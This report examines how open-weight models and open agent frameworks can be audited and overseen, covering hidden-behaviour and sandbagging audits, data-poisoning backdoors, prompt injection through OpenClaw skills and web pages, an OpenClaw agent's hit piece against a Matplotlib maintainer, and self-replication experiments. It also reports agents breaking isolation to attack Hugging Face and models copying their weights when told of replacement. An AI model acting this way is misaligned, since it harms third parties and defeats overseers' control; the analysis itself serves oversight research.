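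Customers of a closed model normally have black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, and a fully open model such as Olmo 3 also comes with the training data and code. The table shows how an auditor could approach the same three questions with each level of access.

| Question | Paid service | Weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model memorise a test? | Compare its scores on the test and on new questions | Also measure how predictable it finds the test's exact wording | Also search the training data for the test |
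| Does it hide a behaviour? | Try many prompts | Also examine its internal activity, or fine-tune it to bring the behaviour out | Also look for training examples that could have taught the behaviour |
| Does it treat some users differently? | Send the same request under different names | Also look for what inside the model causes the difference | Also check whether the training data contain the same pattern |

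Access to training data helps auditors most when they are checking whether a model has memorised a test. If a model does much worse on new questions than on a public test, it may have memorised the test, or the new questions may be harder. If it assigns unusually high probability to the test's exact wording, the test was probably in its training data, but this evidence is still indirect. Auditors who have the training data can search it for the questions, although a simple search could miss a translated or reworded copy.

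The best way to check for unequal treatment is sometimes to test the paid service. If a bank uses a model to answer customers' letters, an auditor could send 1,000 pairs of letters that differ only in the customer's name and compare the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include black-box access, because it shows how a system behaves in practice. An auditor who tested only the weights would miss any filter or instruction that the bank had added. But replies alone can mislead an auditor. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

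Hidden behaviours are difficult to find with prompts alone. If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is:

(1 − f)^n

An auditor who sends 10,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests. Even with 30,000 requests, the chance is 5 per cent. If the behaviour appears only after a secret phrase, an auditor sending random requests will almost never find it.

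A paid service can also change after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that auditors develop statistical signatures of models to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers get. A downloaded file stays the same, so other people can repeat the test on it years later.

### Deep access without publication

A developer can show auditors a great deal without publishing anything. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe secure research rooms, legal agreements, and interfaces that would let an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit for closed developers. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies mainly on the kind of access customers have. The next takes months and includes partial access to the model's internals, confidential documents and interviews with staff. At that level, an auditor may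 learn things that nobody could discover by downloading a model.

The legal minimum is much lower. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the least access that satisfies the code of practice for the EU's AI Act is black-box access for at least 20 business days, which can give only basic assurance. Developers who sign the code must also let outside evaluators monitor the model after release, with access to the versions that have the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

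Published weights therefore help mainly by making auditors independent of the developer. The developer of a closed model chooses its auditors, sets their terms and can end the arrangement. Competitors, foreign governments and sceptical academics can all examine an open-weight model themselves and check one another's results.

### Research that used open models

In their review of open problems, Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the strongest ones. They cite work by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examines the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1. One of its methods is activation patching, which an ordinary paid service doesn't allow. Researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another, and if the answer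 changes, that part probably helped to produce it. This can help to show whether the reasoning a model writes down actually leads to its answer.

The "glitch tokens" that an Ai2 developer mentioned to Linåker and colleagues illustrate what each level of access adds. A model splits text into tokens using a fixed list, which developers usually draw up from a separate, smaller collection of text, so some tokens on the list hardly ever appear in training. GPT-2's list, for instance, includes fragments of internet usernames. The model learns almost nothing about such tokens, and a prompt that contains one can produce nonsense or help someone get past the safeguards.

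Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect these tokens from the weights. A model stores a row of numbers for each token. Training rarely adjusts the rows of rare tokens in the usual way, so they tend to stay close to zero or resemble one another. Land and Bartolo picked the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each model and tested them with prompts that would make the model repeat a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent. The test typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of all of a model's tokens.

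To confirm the explanation, Land and Bartolo needed to know how often each token had appeared in training, which developers rarely reveal. Ai2 had published the training data for its OLMo model, and in that model the suspicious rows did belong to the rarest tokens. The researchers also tested all 49,575 of the model's tokens and found 191 faulty ones. The shortlist of 993 they had drawn up from the weights included 175 of these.

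Ai2 has also built a tool that lets users search the training data for the sources of an answer. It finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows the training documents that contain them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). The training text for one OLMo model contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, but a search takes only about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index sorted in advance.

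When OLMo solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the tool found one step of the model's working in the training data. That step was the standard formula for the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which appears in many textbooks, so finding it there does not mean the model had memorised the problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer.

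The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank a code snippet's true source first after someone renamed the snippet's variables, because each new name broke up the matching text. The problem was worst in longer passages.

### Looking inside the weights

Since the weights contain no readable rules, auditors need tools to interpret a model's internal activity. So far these tools have helped only modestly.

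Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having secret geopolitical loyalties. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

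With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many texts for the suspect model to continue, without the usual conversation format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

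Auditors may still need the weights despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues class the best tool as black-box, but it needs a degree of control over the model's input that a chat service may not offer and that anyone with the weights has. Their investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes failed to interpret useful evidence. A human expert or a stronger model might have done better. The experiment itself also depended on open weights. Sheshadri and colleagues built their test models from Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so they could publish them for other researchers to try their own methods on.

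Other auditors with similar access have also struggled. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team with access to the internals of five models correctly judged whether each was concealing its abilities in only one case. When the team could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

### Poisoned training data

An outsider could plant a hidden behaviour in a model because developers train on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many malicious documents it takes to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

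They found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, while 100 were not. The number was the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the malicious documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the experiments don't show whether so few documents could teach a model a more dangerous behaviour in pre-training. The attack also hasn't been shown to work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

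Closed models face the same threat, since their developers also train on web text. Published training data would let outsiders search for malicious documents, but they would need some idea of what to look for. In the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, 250 malicious ones would be about one in 13 million.

Automated scanners may help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner missed about one in eight of the backdoored models, and passing the scan does not formally guarantee that a model is clean.

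### Audits of derivatives

An audit of the original model may be a poor guide to the safety of a derivative. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on primary-school mathematics problems weakened its safeguards. A company that made a mathematics tutor this way could therefore not rely on Meta's safety tests, even if its own training data contained nothing harmful. As the paper's title indicates, fine-tuning can also make safety test results less consistent, so a single reassuring test may not be enough.

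*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for this. Safety training may affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer, in which case a model that no longer opens with a refusal may give the harmful answer. Safety may also depend on a small part of the weights, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Or models may tend to revert towards what they learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training did. Whatever the cause, a company has to test the finished derivative, because screening its examples for harmful content will let the harmless ones through.

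Few people who publish derivatives are likely to do this thoroughly, and Qwen alone has far more derivatives than outside auditors could examine. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also note that open models often pass through several developers, any of whom could add a backdoor.

### The decline in published training data

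The data auditors need are available for a shrinking share of the models people download. In a study by Longpre and colleagues, trained annotators recorded what developers disclosed about 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. The table shows each category's share of downloads up to August 2025.

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
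| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed training data had more downloads than models with publicly available training data.

This may reflect a change in which models people download, rather than greater secrecy among individual developers. The figures cover every kind of model, including image generators. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads went to small models that analyse text instead of writing it, such as Google's BERT, which learned from well-known public sources. Since then people have moved towards image generators and chatbots, whose developers have more commercial reasons to keep their data private. Either way, auditors can compare fewer of the models in current use with their training data.

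### Do many eyes find the flaws?

Supporters of open-source software often say that if enough people look at a program, somebody will spot each bug. This is partly true of well-known models. For example, at least four outside organisations tested GLM-5.3 within about two months of its release, and their main findings agreed.

Most models get no such attention, and even popular ones soon lose it. Studies that Linåker and colleagues review found that many users try a new model and soon leave for the next one. They also found that people who maintain models mostly try to improve performance, whereas software maintainers spend more of their time fixing bugs. So a model may get intense scrutiny for a few weeks and very little afterwards, even if hospitals or banks continue to use it for years.

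Outsiders' reports sometimes lead to repairs. While studying glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo noticed that Google's Gemma models and 01.AI's Yi models were splitting HTML tags that they should have treated as single tokens. Google's team released a fix. 01.AI advised people not to use the "fast" version of its software for splitting text.

But neither response helped people who already had copies unless they heard about the problem and acted on it. Tse and colleagues point out that one flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products. If the fix changes the weights, anyone who fine-tuned the old version may have to redo the fine-tuning and testing. Attackers can also use a public report of the flaw to target copies that nobody has updated.

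## How do open agent frameworks change oversight?

An agent's behaviour depends on its framework as well as its model, so an audit of the model covers only part of it. If the framework is open, outsiders can inspect it too, but users can also remove its controls, which is a problem when the users themselves need oversight.

### Five places to intervene

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear old files from a company's shared online folder, and the agent is about to delete current files too. Oversight could act at five points:

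- The model could refuse, but probably won't, because deleting files is an ordinary request.
- The model's provider, meaning the company that runs it, receives the text of each step and might notice the mistake, though perhaps only after the files have gone.
- The framework could ask the employee to approve each deletion, and its logs would show afterwards what the agent did.
- The machine could limit the damage, for example if it holds no password that allows deletions.
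- The storage service could block a mass deletion or keep deleted files for a month.

Openness directly affects the first three points. The table shows who controls them in each combination of model and framework. The machine's owner and the services the agent contacts can intervene in all four combinations.

| Combination | Model's refusals | Monitoring by the provider | Permissions and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
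| Closed model, closed framework | Model's developer | Model's developer or its partner | Framework's developer, within which users choose settings |
| Closed model, open framework | Model's developer | Model's developer or its partner | User, who can rewrite them |
| Open-weight model, closed framework | Whoever runs the weights | Whoever runs the weights | Framework's developer, within which users choose settings |
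| Open-weight model, open framework | Whoever runs the weights | A hosting company, or nobody but the user | User, who can rewrite them |

Claude Code running on Claude is an example of the first combination. Anthropic makes both the framework and the model and sees the requests, which is how it detected the hackers who used Claude Code for spying in 2025.

If someone connects OpenClaw to Claude instead, Anthropic can still monitor the requests and close the account. But it can't make the user keep the approval prompts, and it sees the effect of a command only if the framework sends the output back to the model. If Anthropic closes the account, the user can switch OpenClaw to another company's model.

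A business that runs Qwen inside its own unpublished customer service software is an example of the third combination. Auditors can download Qwen, but they can't see the instructions and permissions the software gives it unless the business shares them. Oversight then depends mainly on the business's own staff.

When OpenClaw uses an open-weight model, oversight depends largely on where the model runs. A hosting company can still monitor the requests, but if the user runs the model at home, others may not be able to see what the agent is doing until it contacts an outside service.

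Outside services often can't tell that a visitor is an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only seven publish stable identifiers and internet addresses that a website can check. Six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser. Browser Use, which has an open framework, advertises that its agent browses "like a human". OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, so a website can confirm where it came from. OpenAI can keep the signing key on its own servers. An open framework on a home computer could sign requests too, but its user would hold the key and could stop using it.

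### An agent that several companies served

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers, rejected the code, and an article attacking his character then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent kept running on GitHub while nobody claimed responsibility, as The Decoder reported in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

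The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator had also put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh.

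The permissions didn't help either, because the operator wanted the agent to work alone. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. Its standing instructions included "Don't stand down", but nothing like the elaborate prompts people use to get past a model's refusals. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. It became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

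Much of this depends on the account of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. In all three cases the provider's monitoring would have been a weak defence, because a provider that saw only a few of the steps would have struggled to tell research for an attack from research for an ordinary blog post.

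A closed framework could have required a person to approve the article before publication, but many have no such requirement. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet, a closed browser agent, gives users no way to intervene between making a request and getting the result.

### OpenClaw's security record

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that in OpenClaw's early design, add-ons called skills ran with the same privileges as the person operating the agent, with no sandbox between a skill and the part of the framework that approves commands. OpenClaw also saved downloaded skills without verifying a digital signature, a check that would have shown whether someone had altered them.

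A skill consists mostly of written instructions, so a malicious one can do damage just by getting the model to misuse access the user has already granted, without exploiting any flaw in the code. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says installing such a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, including any accounts the agent has logged in to.

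Users don't always choose the skills themselves. *VeriGrey* (2026), which describes a method of testing agents, notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, lets an agent find and install other skills when it needs them. Anyone can upload a skill, so a stranger's instructions could reach an agent without its user reading them.

Connections to tools and websites create a similar weakness. A model receives a web page in the same form as its user's instructions, so it may follow a command that somebody has hidden in the page, an attack called prompt injection. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a report by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the user's computer during ordinary browsing. Closed agents have had the same problem. Staufer and colleagues record prompt injection flaws in two of the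 five browser agents they studied, including Comet. They also found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools, but they worked from public documents and did not test how safe those connections are.

These findings describe OpenClaw as it was in early 2026. The second major version changed its security, so some of the weaknesses may be gone.

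### Policing the add-on registry

Early counts of malicious or vulnerable skills varied. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12 per cent. Of these, 335 tried to get users to install the same data-stealing program for Macs, so the total mostly reflects one campaign. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender figure of about 17 per cent for skills from the first few weeks. Cisco's figure of 26 per cent, cited in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, is for skills with at least one vulnerability, and many of those skills were probably written in good faith.

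The registry then grew much faster than anyone could review it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June, 91 days later, a net increase of about 350 a day. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each new skill, reviewing them all would take 11 people working eight hours every day, more people than the OpenClaw Foundation employed full-time in August.

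Other users offered little guidance either. In June, 78 per cent of skills had neither a star nor a comment, although half of all skills had been downloaded more than about 500 times. Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of the skills for signs of 12 kinds of sensitive access. They found signs of at least one in 85 per cent of the skills they could read, most often running commands (58 per cent) or using the network (57 per cent). Useful skills often need such access, so it doesn't show that a skill is dangerous, but it does mean that a reviewer couldn't safely skip many of them.

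ClawHub displays results from three automatic scanners. One uses a language model, one looks for suspicious patterns in the files, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus programs. All three gave a definite verdict on 61,990 skills, and they disagreed about 23,702 of them, or 38 per cent. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446.

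To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They settled their disagreements by discussion and flagged 69 skills as needing a closer look. The table compares the scanners' results with the reviewers' judgement, with the sample weighted to represent the 276 skills it came from.

| Scanner | Share of the skills people flagged that it also flagged | Share of its own flags that people agreed with |
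|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Pattern matching | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Even the language model missed about four in ten of the skills that worried the reviewers. The reviewers would have flagged 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures may not hold for the whole registry, because the 276 skills all had files that had not changed since March and could be matched exactly to an archive. A flag also meant only that a person should look at the skill, not that it was malicious. Still, a user who sees three clean results on ClawHub has good reason to read the skill before installing it.

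The registry also became harder for outsiders to study. Publishing a framework's source code does not oblige anyone to keep related records public, and between March and June the public archive of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments. Xiong and Zhang could continue their study only because they had saved copies.

### What agent developers disclose

*The AI Agent Index* compares open and closed frameworks more broadly. Its first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 general-purpose agents that people could use without programming skills and recorded 45 pieces of information about each. The cut-off date was 31 December 2025, and the 30 agents do not include OpenClaw.

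Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer had published no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only nine had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

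A gap in the index may mean that a developer did the work and kept it private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

Seven of the 30 agents have open frameworks, and as a group they are not obviously better or worse than the rest. OpenAI's Codex, which is open, has its own safety report, but the only agent with information for all eight safety items was Claude Code, which is closed. Four agents that can act by themselves had no documented way for a user to stop them. Two of these, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, have open frameworks, while HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx are closed. A programmer could read n8n's code to find out how to stop it, or add a stop button, whereas a HubSpot customer would have to ask the company.

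Almost all 30 agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the three companies behind these models could monitor most of this market, whatever frameworks people use. They could monitor less of it if more agents moved to open-weight models that users run themselves.

### What users can repair

The researchers who found OpenClaw's weaknesses could read its code and say exactly where each problem was. Outsiders have also built protections for it. *ClawKeeper* (2026) presents a set of add-ons that make OpenClaw inspect its own security every day and report to an administrator. The add-ons also detected, for example, an attempt to send passwords to an outside contact. The evidence consists of selected demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many attacks ClawKeeper would miss.

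Xiong and Zhang counted 2,151 changes to OpenClaw's code in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026. Developers working at this pace can fix flaws within days, but every change can also introduce new ones, and no outside reviewer could read all the changes.

A company can modify an open framework to require approval for payments, keep permanent logs and run every command in a sandbox, without waiting for the developer. A reckless user can also remove all three safeguards, so hardening works best for people who want to be protected. OpenClaw's critics and supporters can both be right because they are often talking about different users.

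Closed laboratories can oversee the model, the framework and the machines it runs on, and they still miss things. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Rodriguez (2026), introducing a podcast episode about the incident, says that Hugging Face reported the break-in days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. OpenAI did at least control the agents once it understood what had happened.

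### Could openness produce agents that no one can stop?

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework for releasing weights leaves out loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Tse and colleagues say they omitted it because there is "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes this risk worse than releasing a model as a closed service. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. Their red-zone limits, borrowed from the broader framework, do include loss of control, so a developer who followed both documents would still have to test for it.

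Whether the claim holds depends on both how likely an agent is to start acting outside anyone's control and how easily people can stop it once it does.

They have a reasonable case on the first point. Publishing weights doesn't change how a model behaves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measured whether agents started more copies of themselves than a task required, and found large differences between models. Some copied themselves every time, while two versions of Claude did the work without using excess resources. These differences presumably come from training, which developers can do well or badly whether or not they publish the weights. The best-known case of agents escaping their limits, the attack on Hugging Face, also involved a closed laboratory.

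Open weights make it easier for an agent to become independent of the model's developer. If an agent that uses a closed model copies its framework to a stranger's server, the copy still has to send requests to the developer, who can cut it off. To become independent, the agent would have to steal the weights. An agent that uses an open-weight model can copy the weights along with its framework or download them again.

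In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Palisade Research told each agent to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model and its framework there. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests. Each target had one simple, deliberate flaw and no additional defences.

| Model | Successful attempts, excluding refusals | Runs in which the model refused |
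|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

The closed models installed copies of Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. Claude's high score is evidence that a skilled closed model could spread an open one. Built-in safeguards also seem to matter, since the larger Qwen model refused in 62 per cent of its runs. But a person who wanted to release such an agent could remove that safeguard first.

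In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the new copies continued to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

Whether such a chain would keep growing outside a test depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it:

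R = n × s

The number of copies grows if R = n × s is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, where n is the number of machines a copy attacks in its lifetime and s is its chance of success each time. At the larger Qwen model's 19 per cent success rate, each copy would need to attack at least six machines for the number to grow. The rate fell to between 6 and 9 per cent in the later stages of the researchers' tests, where copies attacked new targets. At those rates, each copy would need to attack at least 12 to 17 machines.

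Real conditions would be much harder. The researchers supplied target machines with data-centre graphics processors, which most computers lack. The smaller Qwen model's weights would take up about 54 GB at two bytes per number, so a company might notice the transfer, and the owner of an expensive processor would probably notice someone else using it. Real targets also have more than one layer of defence. The experiment shows that open-weight models have the basic skills, but it doesn't show that they could spread through the internet today.

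Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which advanced models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after being told they would be replaced. In their own experiment, a person asked for the copying, so it did not test whether a model would copy itself without instructions. The more immediate danger is therefore that someone deliberately releases a self-copying agent, as people already do with computer worms. Tse and colleagues could call that misuse, but the agent might be just as hard to stop as one that copied itself without being asked.

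The trend is also unfavourable. Claude's success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 nine months later. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by several months, they will probably reach similar rates on this test. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on its self-replication results.

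*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model became public, governments could not prevent people from using it if it were small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors. If only a limited group had the weights, authorities might be able to prevent further spread, but would struggle to confirm that no other copies existed. The same would be true if someone stole the weights of a closed model, so keeping a model closed helps only as long as its developer keeps the weights secure.

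*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents from many organisations operate in an open environment, no party has the authority to shut down a population of agents that has begun to copy itself. Cloud companies and owners of hacked computers could each remove the copies on their own machines, but someone would have to find every copy.

Tse and colleagues' claim is therefore sound as a description of how often agents escape control, since no recorded case depended on open weights. It is much weaker as a reason to ignore the risk when deciding on a release. They acknowledge in their framework that developers can't recall published weights or see who is using them, and a developer would need to do both to shut down an agent that had started to spread.

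## Who is answerable for harm from an open model?

An open-weight model can pass through several people's hands before it harms anyone, and no law clearly divides responsibility among them. An injured person will usually do best to pursue the business that gave them access to the model. The base developer has some duties to regulators, mainly in the European Union, while the people between the developer and that business have very few. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes, and the answer is no clearer when the harm is unintended.

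### One bad answer

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. The licence forbids using the model for safety advice without human supervision. A German software firm fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of customer service conversations and uploads the result to Hugging Face, with a note saying it tested the model only on orders and refunds. A stranger compresses the firm's version and reposts it under a new name, without the licence or the note. A French shop that sells cleaning products downloads this copy and puts it in its customer service agent.

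A customer asks the agent whether she can mix a descaler with bleach. The agent's answer is yes, so she mixes them, breathes in chlorine gas and goes to hospital.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Likely legal position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | People would adapt the model, but not who or how | Test whether safe answers survive ordinary fine-tuning | Owes regulators a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
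| German firm | It had not tested safety advice | Test its version on dangerous questions | Probably has no duties as a model provider, but might face a claim |
| Stranger | Perhaps only the file's size and speed | Keep the licence, the note and a link to the firm's version | Probably has no duties as a model provider, and is hard to find |
| Hugging Face | What the uploader wrote | Require every upload to name its licence and parent model | Is not the model's provider |
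| Shop | What it sold and what customers might ask | Test the agent, or pass safety questions to a person | Must disclose that the agent is AI, and is the likeliest target of a claim |
| Customer | What the agent and the labels told her | Check the labels | Might get less compensation if she ignored a clear warning |

The shop had the best chance of preventing the accident. It knew it sold both descaler and bleach, and a few dozen test questions might have exposed the problem. It was also the only party that dealt directly with the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind a French court, but its reasoning did not depend on who had trained the model.

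The shop could try to recover its costs from the others, but it would probably fail. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim liability, the shop may know the stranger only by a username, and suing a company in China is expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified in many stages and in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

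The customer might also have a claim against the German firm. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the firm gave its model away to attract customers, a court would have to decide whether that was commercial. The firm could also argue that its own version was safe and that the stranger's compression caused the fault.

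### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as the provider. If a developer uploads its model to a hub, the provider is the developer rather than the hub. A developer can be a provider even if it releases the model for free, as long as the release is part of a commercial activity, and it can be based anywhere. The Chinese company is therefore probably a provider even if it has no customers or offices in Europe.

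A developer outside the EU can avoid this by clearly ruling out distribution and use there. If another business then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that business becomes the model's provider. A business that overlooked such a clause could take on duties it cannot fulfil, such as summarising training data it has never seen.

Providers of open models have fewer duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

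| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
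| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission (2025) justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, since to qualify a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. But the shop could not have learned from the weights what anyone had tested. The exemption therefore removes a duty to inform other businesses in a case where that information might have prevented the accident.

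To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research, adds conditions above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The licence for Mistral's Large 4 seems not to qualify, because a company needs a separate licence to offer the model as a service.

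The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria, so the Chinese company's ban on unsupervised safety advice might be compatible with the EU's open-source exemption. The Open Source Initiative, which has the best-known definition of open source, would not call a model with that restriction open source.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

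C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Training the Chinese company's model took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, below the limit. A model four times as large, trained on the same text, would take about 1.2 × 10^25 and lose the exemption.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. It can try to avoid the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk. This is sensible for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if it has an equivalent impact.

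### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original:

M > C / 3

M is the number of operations used for the modification. When someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, M is roughly proportional to the number of tokens used. The German firm used 50 million tokens and would have needed more than 5 trillion, or over 100,000 times as many, to pass the limit. Compressing a model takes even less computing power, so the stranger is even further from becoming a provider.

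If the firm didn't know and couldn't estimate how much computing power the original had taken, the European Commission would use a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations instead. The firm's fine-tuning took about 10^19 operations, less than a 3,000th of that threshold. (For a model with systemic risk, the threshold would be a third of 10^25.) The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

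Modifiers that cross the threshold need to document only their own changes and the data they used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

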